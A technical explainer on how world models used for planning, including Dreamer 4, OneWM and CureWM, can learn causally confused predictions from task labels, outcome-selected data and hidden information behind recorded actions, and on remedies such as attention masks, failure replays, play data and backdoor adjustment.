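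wᵢⱼ = exp(sᵢⱼ) / Σₘ exp(sᵢₘ), where m also runs over R(i).

The score sᵢⱼ measures the match between token i's query and token j's key. R(i) contains only world tokens, whose vectors are the same in both runs, so the scores, the weights and the sum are also the same. The rest of the layer processes each token separately and cannot introduce a difference. The claim therefore holds after the next layer, and so after every layer. Dreamer 4 takes the predicted frame from world tokens, which gives

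p(x′ | h, a, g) = p(x′ | h, a).

For a rollout of T steps that starts from a recorded history h₀, it follows that

p(a₁, x₁, …, a_T, x_T | h₀, g) = Πₜ π(aₜ | hₜ₋₁, g) · p(xₜ | hₜ₋₁, aₜ).

The label g appears only in the policy π. Two tasks can still lead to very different imagined futures, but only because the policy chooses different actions.

The proof requires the sum in the denominator to leave out the forbidden tokens. Computing the weights over all tokens and then setting the forbidden ones to zero would let the agent tokens' keys still affect the denominator, so the label could scale the remaining weights up or down. The usual solution is to set the forbidden scores to minus infinity before computing the weights. A normalisation step that averaged over all tokens would also invalidate the proof.

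A programmer can check the implementation by changing the label, keeping all other inputs and the random noise the same, and comparing the generated frames. The frames should be identical, apart from rounding error. The check works on an untrained network with random weights, so it can catch a mistake before training.

### How one exception breaks the guarantee

A₂ must not read G₁, although the policy head uses G₁ to choose A₂. If A₂ read G₁, it would pick up information about the label in one layer, and O₂ would read A₂ in the next. The prediction of the second frame would then depend on the label, even though O₂ never reads an agent token.

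An exception can also corrupt later predictions without affecting the first. If O₂ could read G₁, the label would affect the second frame, and then the third, whose tokens read O₂. A test that generated only one frame would miss this.

In Dreamer 4, one in every four attention layers works across time steps, and the rest work within a single time step. The mask has to hold in both kinds, because information that leaks in one can spread through the other.

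The label can reach a predicted frame only by leaving the agent tokens, so closing every exit from those tokens blocks every route. One open exit is usually enough to create a route, because the observation tokens can read all the world tokens in their time step. An open route does not force the network to use the label, but the diamond and drawer examples show why training might encourage it to.

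### What the mask does not block

The mask stops the label from changing a prediction, but the policy and reward losses can still change the weights that produce the predictions. Training adjusts each weight according to its gradient, which measures how the loss would change if the weight changed. The agent token takes the world tokens as input, so the policy loss depends on the weights that computed them, and training on that loss adjusts those weights too. Finetuning could therefore make the video predictions worse for every task, for example if features that reveal the player's next action displaced features needed to draw the next frame.

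Hafner and colleagues guard against this in two ways. During agent finetuning, they keep training the transformer on video prediction, so a change that makes the video worse increases the total loss. They also divide each loss by a running estimate of its typical size so that no single loss overwhelms the others. The video and policy losses partly use different clips, which is a choice about training data.

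During imagination training, the transformer stays frozen and only the policy and value heads change. The policy's score now comes from the model's own predictions, so if policy updates could change the transformer, they could also change the predicted frames, and the imagined score might rise without any improvement in the policy. The policy can still exploit errors the frozen model already has, but its updates cannot create new ones.

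Hafner and colleagues add in a footnote, without giving figures, that training the whole transformer in this phase brings small additional benefits but takes more compute. Training then has to keep using the video, reward and imitation losses to preserve what the network has learned. The mask would still keep the label out of the predictions, since the proof holds for any weights, but the predictor would change while the policy learned from it.

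Other developers deliberately let the agent's losses update the predictor. Hansen and Wang, for example, give an embedding of each task's written instruction to the reward and policy heads and backpropagate the reward loss through the dynamics transformer.

Such sharing can even improve the predictions. *Can World and Action Modeling Benefit Each Other under Unified Causal Training?* (Su, Lin and colleagues, 2026) compared two robot models with the same architecture. One learned only to predict video from actions, while the other, OneWM, also learned to generate actions. On three simulated benchmarks, OneWM's predicted video scored 0.5 to 0.6 decibels higher in PSNR, a measure of pixel accuracy. The paper contrasts this with NVIDIA's report on Cosmos 3, where training on actions slightly reduced the quality of the video. Higher pixel accuracy on recorded actions may not mean better predictions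 for actions that don't fit the task.

The proof also holds the frames and actions fixed, so the network can still infer the task from them, for instance when a player carries an iron pickaxe down a mine shaft.

### Alternatives to the mask

A designer could train a dynamics network that never receives the label and give the label to a separate policy network. No connection leads from the policy network to the dynamics network, so the label cannot affect the predictions, and the policy loss cannot change the dynamics network's weights. This guarantee is stronger than the mask's.

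A separate policy requires a second network, and Dreamer 4's results suggest that this network should start from the pretrained world model. Hafner and colleagues trained one imitation policy from random weights, which made an iron pickaxe in 0.6 per cent of episodes, and another from the pretrained world model, which made one in 16.9 per cent. A designer could keep this advantage by copying the pretrained transformer, finetuning the copy into a policy and using the original to generate frames. The weights would take up twice as much memory. The computation for a rollout would increase by at most about a quarter, because each frame already takes four passes and the policy would add one.

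Stopping gradients is another way to protect the predictor's weights. When the agent tokens read the world tokens, the program treats what they read as constant, so the policy loss cannot change how the network computed it. But if both kinds of token pass through the same weight matrices, the policy loss can still change those matrices through the agent tokens' own computations, so the agent tokens also need their own weights.

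Stopping gradients does not keep the label out of the predictions. If the observation tokens can attend to the agent tokens, the label still reaches them whenever the network runs, and the video loss can train the network to use it. The mask and stopped gradients solve different problems, and a designer can combine them. Using both, with separate weights for the agent tokens, gives the same guarantee as using two networks.

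Task dropout replaces the label with a blank in a random share of the training examples. This works well in the drawer example because the blanks lead the network to learn what pulling and pushing do, and after that the label doesn't improve its predictions.

Dropout does not solve the problem in the diamond example, where only successful clips had the label. The network learns to predict 0.10 when the label is blank and 1 when it is present, however often the label is blanked, so a planner that supplies the label gets the wrong prediction. Leaving the label blank in every rollout would prevent this, but then there is little reason to train with the label.

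| Method | Can the label change a prediction? | Can the policy loss change the predictor? | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention mask | No | Yes, unless the transformer is frozen | Almost none |
| Separate networks | No | No | A second network |
| Stopped gradients without a mask | Yes | Only through shared weights | The policy cannot adapt the predictor's features |
| Task dropout | Yes, when the label is present | Yes | Capacity for predictions with and without the label |

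For most designers who want a shared network, the mask is the best default because it gives an exact guarantee with almost no overhead. Separate networks are worth the extra memory if the predictor has to stay unchanged, for example because several teams use it to compare their policies.

### Kairos

An attention mask may serve a different purpose and still let the instruction influence the video. *Kairos* (2026), a technical report by the Kairos Team, describes a world action model with one transformer for video and a smaller one for actions, connected through attention. Tokens for past frames attend only to the past. Tokens for future actions attend to the past frames and one another, but not to the future frames. The robot can therefore skip generating the video when it only needs an action, which saves a lot of computation.

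This mask does not restrict the instruction. The model generates both video and actions from an internal state that includes the instruction, and one training stage is meant to make the video transformer "task-sensitive and instruction-aware". A planner could use the videos to compare candidate actions only if those actions affected the predicted frames, and the team's description of the mask does not explain how they would. The team lists validation of counterfactual actions (actions other than the recorded ones) as future work.

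*Kairos*'s training includes another possible source of error that no mask could block. The team builds pairs of outcomes for the same task and trains the model to prefer the better one, judged by criteria such as task completion, safety and stable contact. A policy should have this preference, but in a predictor it could cause optimism bias, a tendency to predict success for actions that would fail. The criteria also include agreement with what happened in the recordings, which should reduce the bias.

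### OneWM

OneWM also has one half for video and one for actions. The tokens for a future frame attend to the video so far and all actions up to that frame. The action tokens attend only to the initial observed frames and the actions so far. During training, the model receives either the true actions or noisy versions that it has to denoise, so it learns both to predict the results of given actions and to choose actions itself.

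Su and colleagues tested the connection from actions to video by training two other versions of the model. In one, the video tokens cannot read the actions. In the other, they can, but the actions are always noisy during training.

| Version | LIBERO | LIBERO-Plus |
|---|---|---|
| Video cannot read actions | 92.45 | 53.37 |
| Video reads noisy actions | 92.60 | 52.50 |
| OneWM (noisy and true actions) | 94.95 | 59.27 |

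The figures are success rates in per cent on two sets of simulated robot tasks; LIBERO-Plus adds disturbances such as a moved camera or different lighting. Opening the path from actions to video made little difference by itself, but success rates improved when the model also trained on true actions. The attention mask in this ablation differs from Dreamer 4's, which blocks the path from the task to video.

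OneWM does not block that path. Both halves receive the instruction through cross-attention, which passes information from the encoded text to their tokens. The video half also started as Wan2.2, a model already trained to generate video from text.

Removing the text from the video half would not block the instruction, because the action half would still read the text and the video tokens read the action tokens. The instruction would therefore reach the video in two steps, as in the example with A₂ and G₁. This would happen even when a planner supplies the actions, because they still pass through the action half. Dreamer 4 avoids the problem by carrying the command in its action tokens and the task in separate agent tokens.

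This route matters when OneWM generates its own experience. Su and colleagues had it alternate between choosing 32 actions and predicting their results, starting each round from the last predicted frame. They ran 16 rounds, covering 25.6 seconds, with the same instruction throughout. The resulting videos show progress on tasks such as opening a drawer. The actions may have caused this progress, but the video half also received the instruction, which could itself have led it to show the drawer opening. Replaying the same actions with a different instruction could distinguish the two explanations.

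### Dreamer 4's results and the missing ablation

Hafner and colleagues tested their agents in the real game over 1,000 hour-long episodes, each starting in a new world with an empty inventory. A fixed sequence of task labels guided the agent from gathering wood to mining diamonds. The table gives the percentage of episodes in which the agent obtained each item.

| Item | Imitation from scratch | Imitation from the world model | After imagination training |
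|---|---|---|---|
| Stone pickaxe | 53.8 | 89.4 | 90.1 |
| Iron ore | 26.5 | 62.9 | 66.7 |
| Iron ingot | 4.3 | 27.8 | 39.5 |
| Iron pickaxe | 0.6 | 16.9 | 29.0 |
| Diamond | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.7 |

Imagination training helped most with the harder items. The success rate for the iron pickaxe rose from 16.9 to 29.0 per cent, far more than chance would explain over 1,000 episodes. Successful episodes also took about 13 minutes instead of 17. The diamond result is based on only seven episodes.

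These gains are indirect evidence that the predictions depend on the actions. If imagined rollouts had shown an iron pickaxe whenever the label named one, the policy could have succeeded in them without learning the steps that produce it, and its performance in the real game would probably not have improved much.

The results do not show that the mask was responsible, because Hafner and colleagues do not report an agent without it. In their ablations of the world model, they change the training objective and the transformer's efficiency and measure the quality of the generated video. They also compare agents with and without a task label. Removing the label from the imitation policy that starts from the world model lowers its iron pickaxe rate from 16.9 to 0.1 per cent. This confirms that the policy needs the label, but it does not show what would happen if the predictor could read it too.

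Two later projects that build on Dreamer 4 do not test whether blocking the task prevents causal confusion. Hansen and Wang mainly vary the training data. Despite its title, *CausalDreamer* (2026) uses their model, data and planner and changes only the compressed representation that the dynamics model predicts.

A direct test would finetune two copies of the same pretrained world model, one with the mask and one without. Researchers could give both copies the same frames and actions with different task labels, and check whether the unmasked copy's predictions change. They could also train a policy in each copy and compare the policies in the real environment. The test would not require new pretraining, because the mask has no effect until the agent tokens exist.

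In *MMBench2 World Model Checkpoints*, Hansen and Wang (2026) provide code and the necessary weights for one model of this kind, in a version pretrained on 200 tasks. Pretraining the dynamics transformer for 180,000 steps took 24 GPU-days, so at the same speed, finetuning each copy for 30,000 steps would take about four GPU-days.

However, their dataset might understate the benefit of the mask, because its frames often reveal the task anyway and its recordings include many random and deliberately altered actions. Minecraft recordings would be a harder test, because the same meadow can appear under any of the 20 task labels and the players mostly chose actions that suited their task.

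## Choosing the data the model learns its predictions from

A predictor that never receives the task label can still make the mistake from the diamond example if developers choose its training clips because a task succeeded in them. This selection biases the predictions much as the label would, and an attention mask cannot prevent that bias.

### Selecting clips by outcome

In the diamond example, players dug in 500 of 1,000 clips, and an annotator labelled the 50 clips in which they found a diamond. Suppose a developer trains a network that sees only frames and actions, but draws half of each batch from all 1,000 clips and half from the 50 labelled ones. In the half drawn from all clips, 50 per cent show digging and 5 per cent show both digging and a diamond. In the half drawn from the labelled clips, every clip shows both. Over the whole batch, the shares are 75 and 52.5 per cent, so the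 network learns

P(diamond | dig) = 0.525 / 0.75 = 0.70

instead of 0.10. A planner then digs instead of taking the sure reward of 0.3, although the network has no task input. It makes the same mistake whenever the extra draws from the labelled clips make up more than an eighth of the batch. As with the hindsight labels, validation clips drawn in the same way would not reveal the error.

More generally, let w be the relative frequency with which a clip enters training. With unlimited data, the network learns

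p_w(x′ | h, a) = p(x′ | h, a) · E[w | x′, h, a] / E[w | h, a],

where E stands for the average over the original recordings. The fraction works like the one for hindsight labels, and raises the probability of every outcome that makes a clip more likely to enter training. If w depends only on the history and the action, the fraction equals 1. A developer can therefore show the network extra clips of caves or of digging, but not extra clips of digs that succeeded. In the example, each labelled clip enters training 21 times as often as any other clip. Dividing its loss by 21 would bring the prediction back to 0.10.

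### How Dreamer 4 divides its data

Hafner and colleagues faced this choice when finetuning the Dreamer 4 agent. They used the game-event annotations in the Minecraft recordings to define 20 tasks, such as mining a log, opening a furnace or crafting an iron pickaxe, and to mark when a player earned the reward. They drew half of the training sequences uniformly from all the recordings and the other half from sequences that accomplish one of the tasks. They apply the imitation loss only to the successful half. "To avoid optimistic generations", they apply the video prediction loss only to the uniform half.

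This split suits both outputs because the policy should copy players who succeeded, while the predictor also has to learn how often the same actions fail. But Hafner and colleagues do not report results with the video loss applied to both halves, so the size of the benefit is unknown.

They also do not state which half trains the reward head. The choice matters little for predicting the current step's reward if the frames show whether the player has the diamond. But the head also predicts the next eight rewards, and those predictions would be too optimistic if it were trained only on successful sequences. If it were trained only on the uniform half, it would have few examples of rare rewards to learn from. A designer who copies the method could train the head on both halves and use only its current-step output to score imagined rollouts.

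The mixture also supplies starting points for imagined rollouts. Starting more rollouts shortly before a success gives the policy more practice in those situations. This does not bias the predictions, because the starting frames are part of h.

Uniform sampling removes the developer's selection but not any confounding from the players' own choices.

### Video without recorded actions

Most video, including nearly everything on the web, comes without a record of the actions. Dreamer 4 can still train on it by putting a learned vector in place of the missing action. The best prediction for such a clip is an average over what the behaviour policy π would do:

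p(x′ | h) = Σₐ π(a | h) · p(x′ | h, a).

In the drawer example, operators pulled in about half of the clips, so a model without the actions should predict that a half-open drawer opens half of the time. If the dataset contained only the clips with the task "open the drawer", it should predict 98 per cent. The prediction therefore depends on the operators' tasks even though the model receives no task label. A planner cannot use this prediction to compare actions. The video does teach the model what an opening drawer looks like, but the model needs recorded actions to learn which movements open it.

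Hafner and colleagues measured how many hours of recorded actions this takes. They trained models on all 2,541 hours of Minecraft video but supplied the actions for only some of them. For held-out clips, they compared 16 generated frames with the real ones using PSNR and SSIM. They scaled the scores so that a model trained without actions gets 0 and a model trained with all of them gets 100. With 10 hours of actions, the model scored 53 on PSNR and 75 on SSIM. With 100 hours, 4 per cent of the recordings, it scored 85 and 100. The test was fairly hard because the hours with actions were the first in the dataset and covered fewer players and worlds than a random sample would.

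In another experiment, the training data included actions only for the Overworld, Minecraft's ordinary landscape of forests and oceans. The game's two other dimensions, the Nether and the End, appeared only in video without actions. When the model predicted the results of actions in those two dimensions, it scored 76 for PSNR and 80 for SSIM on the same kind of scale.

A modest amount of action data can make a large video collection useful. But the tests use the players' own actions, which usually fit the situation. Turning the camera also changes almost every pixel, while placing a block changes few, so a model could score well and still handle rare actions badly.

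A model can receive actions and still average over them in its predictions, as in the rollouts that Hansen and Wang blamed on gaps in their data. The 20 largest tasks supply 26 per cent of the frames in their dataset, and the 20 smallest supply 0.7 per cent. They trained their model for another 30,000 steps while sampling every task equally often. To test whether it used the actions, they divided its prediction error with shuffled actions by its error with the correct ones. This ratio, which is 1 for a model that ignores actions, rose by 0.29 on average. It rose by only 0.02 when they trained the dynamics model for the same number of steps with the usual sampling. Their checkpoints include both versions.

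Equal sampling is safe here because each recording had its task from the start and the frames usually show which task it is. If a developer balanced 20 labels derived from game events, as in Dreamer 4, clips with diamonds would become more common in training, which would again be selection by outcome.

### Models that have seen mostly successes

The robot data that world model developers receive often already favor successful attempts. Yin, Mei and colleagues (2026) point out in *PlayWorld* that most action-conditioned models of robot manipulation are trained on human demonstrations collected for imitation learning. Such data contain few failed grasps, so the model has little evidence about what a bad action does.

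In *World Models Dream of Success*, Xu, Hu and colleagues (2026) adapted Ctrl-World, a video model pretrained on the DROID robot dataset, to their scene using only successful demonstrations of picking up a cup and putting it down. They then gave it 71 action sequences that had failed on a real robot arm. In 65 cases, the predicted outcome was closer to a recorded success than to the recorded failure. They measured closeness in a frozen video encoder's compressed representation of the images.

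They also prove that if the data contain only one action for each situation, a predictor can ignore the actions and fit the recorded outcomes just as well. Let f(x, a) be any predictor and π(x) the action recorded in situation x. Then f(x, π(x)) depends only on the situation but gives the same output as f(x, a) on every recorded example, so training need not favour the predictor that uses the action.

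This changes if the data contain two actions from the same situation, one that succeeded and one that failed. A predictor that ignores the action must give both the same probability of success, so its average log loss on the pair is at least 1 bit per example, the loss from always predicting 50%. A predictor that uses the action can get close to zero. The proof shows when the data allow a predictor to ignore actions, but it does not establish that Ctrl-World ignores them for this reason.

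### Repairing a model with failed replays

Xu and colleagues create pairs of this kind in their repair method, CureWM. They take a successful demonstration and change the actions after a certain moment so that, for example, the gripper closes too weakly or opens too early. They run the changed sequence on the robot from the same starting arrangement and record the result. They then fine-tune the model on the failed and successful replays together with ordinary demonstrations, without changing its architecture or training objective.

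On the arm, 40 scripted demonstrations yielded 140 replays, of which 107 failed. After setting some aside for testing, Xu and colleagues trained on 90 failed replays, 24 successful replays and 31 unmodified successes. They trained a baseline model on only the 31 unmodified successes, for the same number of steps. They ran two evaluations, each with 15 failing sequences from demonstrations kept out of training.

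| | Baseline | CureWM |
|---|---|---|
| Failures predicted as success-like, first evaluation | 15 of 15 | 6 of 15 |
| Failures predicted as success-like, second evaluation | 12 of 15 | 4 of 15 |
| Both evaluations | 27 of 30 | 10 of 30 |
| Failure detection (AUROC) | 0.67 | 0.90 |

AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen failure gets a higher alarm score than a randomly chosen success, so 0.5 is chance. The alarm score here is the distance between the predicted outcome and a recording of the successful version of the same episode. This score is useful for evaluating a model, but a robot in a new situation would have no such recording.

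The repair mainly changed the predictions for failing actions. In the first evaluation, their average score fell from 0.184 to −0.027, where positive values mean the prediction is closer to success. For successful actions, it fell only from 0.249 to 0.224. Xu and colleagues also repaired a second model independently, and it predicted success for 12 of the 30 failures.

To test whether more varied successes would be enough, they added the 24 successful replays to the baseline's training data. In the first evaluation, the resulting model still predicted success for all 15 failures. This suggests that the failures in the repaired model's training data made the difference, although that model also learned from more recordings (145, compared with 55 for this control).

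Human judges found fewer false successes than the automatic measure. Three people watched the predictions for the 15 failing sequences of the first evaluation without knowing which model had produced which video. By majority vote, they judged that 8 videos from the adapted but unrepaired model showed a success, whereas the automatic measure counted 13. For the repaired model, the judges counted none and the automatic measure counted 6. The judges did not see the baseline's videos. By both counts, the repaired model produced far fewer false successes, but the figure of 65 out of 71 probably overstates how many predictions a person would take for a success.

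### Optimism and discrimination

A model can also become less optimistic by predicting failure for everything, which is useless for planning. Xu and colleagues found an example in Cosmos Policy, a robot model that also estimates the value of an action sequence. On the simulated LIBERO-10 tasks, it gave a high value to only 2.5 per cent of failures, but also a low value to over 99 per cent of successes.

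On the LIBERO-Goal tasks, CureWM did separate failed actions from successful ones better. The share of failures given a high value fell from 80 to 30 per cent (to between 38 and 43 per cent in three other training runs), and AUROC rose from 0.50 to 0.74. But false alarms on successful actions rose from 31 to 38 per cent. Most of the test sequences came from demonstrations that were also in the models' ordinary training data, so these results are weak evidence of performance on new demonstrations.

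The developer has to run each changed sequence and record the result. Assuming that every changed sequence fails would save robot time, but when Xu and colleagues tried this in simulation, it wrongly labeled 580 of the 822 replays as failures. On held-out data, the gap between the average values of successes and failures was only 0.10, compared with 0.28 when the labels were correct.

Failure data can also harm a policy that shares the model's network. After 5,000 training steps with grasping replays in RoboCasa, a simulated kitchen, Cosmos Policy opened a drawer in 17 of 30 trials instead of 28 and closed a double door in 23 instead of 30. When Xu and colleagues stopped it from imitating the failed replays, it closed the door in all 30 trials again but opened the drawer in only 20. Dreamer 4 likewise trains its policy only on successful sequences.

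### Which failures to collect

Failures for training can come from deliberately changed demonstrations or from the robot's own policy. Xu and colleagues compared the two sources in LIBERO, using 140 failures from each and the same successful replays. The gap between the average values of successes and failures was 0.124 with changed demonstrations and 0.014 with the policy's failures. A changed demonstration matches the original until the change, while the policy's failures differed from its successes from the first step. The types and timing of the failures also differed, so the comparison doesn't show which difference caused the larger gap.

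Failures of a good policy are also slow to collect. Xu and colleagues ran 8,000 simulated episodes to get 238 failures, about one in every 34 episodes. On the real arm, three-quarters of the changed demonstrations failed.

Recorded failures may also need editing. A robot that misses an object often keeps trying, which fills the recording with near-identical attempts. *WorldGuide* (2026) cuts the recording two short action sequences after the annotated start of each failure, then matches the failure with a similar stretch of a successful recording of the same task.

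Data that improves a model's predictions on one task may not improve them on the next. Repairing the model on the cup task did not improve its predictions for picking up a cube. To improve those, Xu and colleagues recorded 112 episodes in 29 scenes, with an operator arranging the objects between scenes.

### Play

In play, a robot interacts with objects without trying to complete one particular task. Yin and colleagues automated this for a robot arm. A vision-language model uses the camera image to propose an instruction, such as pushing an object forward, and an existing robot policy tries to carry it out. Unusual wording makes the policy behave less predictably, which adds variety. Joint limits prevent violent movements, and when an object drifts towards the edge of the workspace, the vision-language model generates an instruction to bring it back. The system can run for up to eight hours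 without supervision.

Training on robot play instead of human demonstrations helped most with the events that demonstrations lack. With six hours of either, the prediction error for successful grasps was almost the same (LPIPS 0.082 for play and 0.084 for demonstrations). Play reduced the error from 0.080 to 0.066 for missed grasps and from 0.090 to 0.077 for sliding objects. With 30 hours of play, the error for successful grasps also fell, to 0.071.

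Robot play can also reduce confounding, because both the instructions and the actions come from what the cameras show. If the world model receives the same images, the choice of action can add little information that the images lack, unlike in the spoon example.

*PlayPolicy* (He, Dou and colleagues, 2026) started from minutes of human play with a multi-fingered hand. A policy trained on these recordings then played by itself, and the world model's predictions kept improving as its training data grew from half an hour to five hours. Neither the policy nor the world model receives a goal. To turn a cube to a chosen orientation, a planner takes action sequences from the play policy, predicts their results with the world model and picks the sequence whose result is closest to the target. On the real hand, the planner got the cube within 0.6 radians (34 degrees) of the target in 90 per cent of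 trials, compared with 38 per cent for the play policy alone.

### Random actions

Choosing actions at random removes confounding, but a robot arm that moves at random rarely touches anything, and it may break what it does touch. When He and colleagues moved the joints of the hand at random, the cube never got close to its target. They did not train a world model on these movements, but recordings of them would contain few of the finger movements that turn a cube.

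Hansen and Wang compared data sources directly in simulation. For each source, they fine-tuned their model on 50 recordings of each of 20 tasks, then used it to plan on the ten tasks it had not seen. The table gives the ratio of prediction error with shuffled actions to prediction error with correct actions, and the planning score from 0 to 1.

| Source of the new data | Error ratio | Planning score |
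|---|---|---|
| No new data | 1.29 | 0.276 |
| Robot stands still | 1.55 | 0.163 |
| Random actions | 2.00 | 0.228 |
| Curiosity | 2.00 | 0.325 |
| Expert policy | 2.04 | 0.362 |
| Human play | 2.42 | 0.362 |
| All five sources | 2.34 | 0.390 |

"Curiosity" means that the agent tried action sequences in the model and carried out those whose predicted outcomes were least reliable. Random actions made the model more sensitive to actions but did not improve its planning score. The expert and human recordings covered the situations that matter for the tasks. They also had an advantage in the error ratio, because the test clips came from these two sources. The planning scores are based on three episodes per task, so small differences mean little.

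A compromise is to let a person or a competent policy bring the gripper to the object, then draw the next few actions at random from a safe set. The robot reaches useful situations, and the random draw breaks the link between the action and what the operator knew. CureWM's changed demonstrations are similar, except that the developer chooses the changes instead of drawing them at random.

### Reweighting existing data

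Reweighting needs no robot time, but it can't supply outcomes that are missing from the data. It may not help much even when they are present. The ordinary training data for Cosmos Policy already included 300 failures. When Xu and colleagues repeated those failures more often, the share of LIBERO-Goal failures with a high value fell only from 79.5 to 78.3 per cent.

In *CAER*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2026) reweight parts of the video instead of whole clips. The background usually fills most of the picture and dominates the training loss, while the few pixels where a gripper touches an object contribute little to it. At each training step, they run the model with and without the action and give more weight to the parts where the two predictions differ. They report that this improves physical consistency and control.

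However, they compute the weights from a noisy version of the recorded future, so the weights can depend on the outcome. Fang and colleagues show that this shifts the learned prediction by Cov(w, v) / E[w], where v is the training target and the covariance and mean are both taken with the model's inputs held fixed. In the diamond example, v is 1 for a diamond and 0 otherwise, and the formula gives a shift of 1.8 / 3 = 0.6, which moves the prediction from 0.10 to 0.70. They argue that their design keeps the shift small.

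The method could also miss causal confusion that comes from the task. The model receives a written instruction, and that instruction stays in place when the method removes the action. If the model already uses "open the drawer" to predict an open drawer, removing the action barely changes the prediction, so the method gives the drawer less weight where the model needs correcting.

### Costs on a real robot

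| Remedy | Robot time | Human work | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep every recorded attempt | None | None | A good policy or operator rarely fails |
| Changed demonstrations | One run for each replay | Resetting the scene and checking the result | Dropped objects; new data for each task |
| Play | Hours to days, partly overnight | Occasional monitoring and resets | Wear; may miss the key moments of a long task |
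| Random actions | Very many hours | Frequent resets | Possible damage; little useful contact |
| Reweighting | None | None | Cannot add missing outcomes; biased if it favours successes |

A good first step is to keep every attempt and sample uniformly from them for the prediction loss, since this takes no extra work. If the robot can run unattended, collecting play data is the best next step because the same recordings serve many tasks. If the model still predicts success when the robot gets a crucial moment wrong, such as closing the gripper or letting go, changed demonstrations of that moment are worth the extra work.

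## Planning errors when past actions reflect hidden information

In the spoon example, the predictor without the task label still gave a 75 per cent chance of a spoon in the left drawer instead of the correct 50. The operators knew where the spoon was, so their choice of drawer was evidence about its position. A robot's choice is not evidence if the robot doesn't know where the spoon is.

The same error can occur even when the recordings contain everything the behaviour policy saw, if the model skips some of it to save computation. Rezende, Danihelka and colleagues (2020) explain why and propose a fix in *Causally Correct Partial Models for Reinforcement Learning*. They define a partial model as one that neither receives nor generates all of the observations.

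### The bear example

In their example, an agent can stay at home for a reward of 0.6 or visit a forest. In the forest it meets a teddy bear or a grizzly bear with equal probability, sees which it is, and then hugs it or runs away. The reward is 1 for hugging a teddy, −0.5 for hugging a grizzly and 0 for running away. An agent that hugs only teddies averages 0.5 per visit, and one that hugs every bear averages 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × (−0.5) = 0.25. Staying at home is therefore the best choice.

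Suppose a partial model predicts the reward for a sequence of actions without generating the bear. Its data come from an agent that hugs 90 per cent of teddies and 10 per cent of grizzlies. The hugging rates here and below are illustrative and not from the paper. In 1,000 visits, the agent hugs 450 teddies and 50 grizzlies, so the average reward for a hug is (450 − 25)/500 = 0.85. The model therefore assigns "visit, then hug" a value of 0.85, and the planner leaves home even though the plan is worth only 0.25.

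Let a₁ be the visit, x₁ the bear, a₂ the hug and r the reward. With unlimited data, the model learns

p(r | h, a₁, a₂) = Σ p(x₁ | h, a₁, a₂) · p(r | x₁, a₂),

where the sum runs over the two bears. By Bayes' rule,

p(x₁ | h, a₁, a₂) = p(x₁ | h, a₁) · π(a₂ | x₁) / Σ p(x₁′ | h, a₁) · π(a₂ | x₁′).

The behaviour policy π appears in the formula, so the prediction depends on how the recorded agent decided when to hug. A hug makes a teddy more likely, even though the hug comes after the meeting and cannot change the bear. The planner needs

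p(r | h, do(a₁), do(a₂)) = Σ p(x₁ | h, a₁) · p(r | x₁, a₂),

which gives each bear a probability of 0.5 and the plan a value of 0.25. This is a case of a general rule that *Causal Machine Learning* calls truncated factorization. To find the effect of an intervention, we write the joint probability as a product with one factor for each variable given its direct causes, then delete the factors for the variables we set ourselves. Here, we delete π.

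Rezende and colleagues add a medical example: a model could learn that leaving hospital makes patients healthier, because doctors discharge people who have recovered.

The interventional formula gives the correct value of a fixed sequence of actions, but a fixed sequence may not be the best plan. If staying at home had a value of 0.4, a planner that considered only fixed sequences would stay there, although visiting the forest and hugging only teddies would have a value of 0.5. To find the better plan, the planner needs a model that also represents what the agent will learn along the way.

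### Pooling two tasks

Suppose the dataset also contains a second task, whose agent hugs every bear it meets. Its hugs reveal nothing about the bear, so a model given this task's label predicts the correct 0.25. The model still predicts 0.85 when given the first task's label.

Now we remove the label and pool 1,000 visits from each agent. The first agent contributes 500 hugs with an average reward of 0.85, and the second contributes 1,000 hugs with an average of 0.25. The model learns (425 + 250)/1,500 = 0.45. This prediction is better than before for the first task and worse for the second, but it is wrong for both.

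In this case the planner still stays at home, because the pooled value of 0.45 is less than 0.6. But if the second agent supplied less than about 26 per cent of the visits, the pooled value would exceed 0.6 and the planner would go to the forest.

An attention mask that blocks the label has the same limit, because it cannot make p(x′ | h, a) equal p(x′ | h, do(a)). Keeping the label does not solve the problem either, because the developer would have to know that the second agent ignored the bear and would have to set the label to that task in every rollout.

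### Which models are safe

A model avoids the error if it generates the bear before the agent chooses to hug or run. It samples a teddy half the time, and the hug can't change that probability because the bear is already part of the history.

The argument extends to longer rollouts. The probability of a sequence of observations under chosen actions is a product of factors p(xₜ | hₜ₋₁, do(aₜ)). If the behaviour policy used only the recorded history and its own randomness, and the data contain the relevant actions, each factor equals p(xₜ | hₜ₋₁, aₜ), which the model learns from the recordings.

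| Model | When its predictions are safe for planning |
|---|---|
| Generates every observation the behaviour policy used | Always |
| Skips observations | In a deterministic environment, or when simulating the behaviour policy itself |
| Skips observations but generates a suitable recorded variable | For plans that use only the starting history, the actions and that variable |

MuZero, a planning system from DeepMind, updates an internal state from the chosen actions and predicts rewards, values and likely actions without generating observations such as the board or the screen. This is safe in chess and Go because the position and the moves determine everything that follows, so a player's move reveals nothing about the skipped positions that the model could not already compute from the starting position and earlier moves.

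Dreamer 4 generates every frame, so it avoids the error in the bear example. But the players in its training recordings may have used information that is missing from the model's context. The transformer's context covers 9.6 seconds, but a player can remember a cave from a minute ago and dig towards it, so digging in the recordings is evidence of a cave. The size of this effect in Minecraft is unknown.

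Generating every observation is slow, and most of the detail in an image is irrelevant to the decision. Generating images also makes search harder, because the number of possible next images is enormous. These problems are the reason to look for a safe partial model.

### Recording the intended action

Whatever the agent saw can influence its action only through the computation that produces the action. The developer can therefore record a variable z from that computation, chosen so that the executed action depends on what the agent saw only through z. In Pearl's terminology, z blocks the "backdoor" path that runs from the action back to the hidden information and from there to the outcome. The backdoor adjustment formula then gives the effect of the action on an outcome y:

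p(y | do(a)) = Σ p(z) · p(y | z, a).

An ordinary conditional probability would weight the terms by p(z | a) instead of p(z), and so treat the action as evidence about z.

The intended action is a convenient choice for z. Many reinforcement learning agents choose an action and then, with a small probability ε, replace it with a random one to explore. The developer records both the intended and the executed action.

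Suppose the first agent's hugging rates in the bear example describe its intentions. When it intends to hug, which is in half of its visits, a hug is worth 0.85. When it intends to run, the bear is a grizzly 90 per cent of the time, so a hug is worth 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × (−0.5) = −0.35. The average over intentions is 0.5 × 0.85 + 0.5 × (−0.35) = 0.25, which is the correct overall value of a hug.

The repair also works on the pooled data without a task label. Taken together, the two agents intend to hug in 75 per cent of visits. A hug is worth 0.45 in those visits and −0.35 in the other 25 per cent, so the weighted average is again 0.25.

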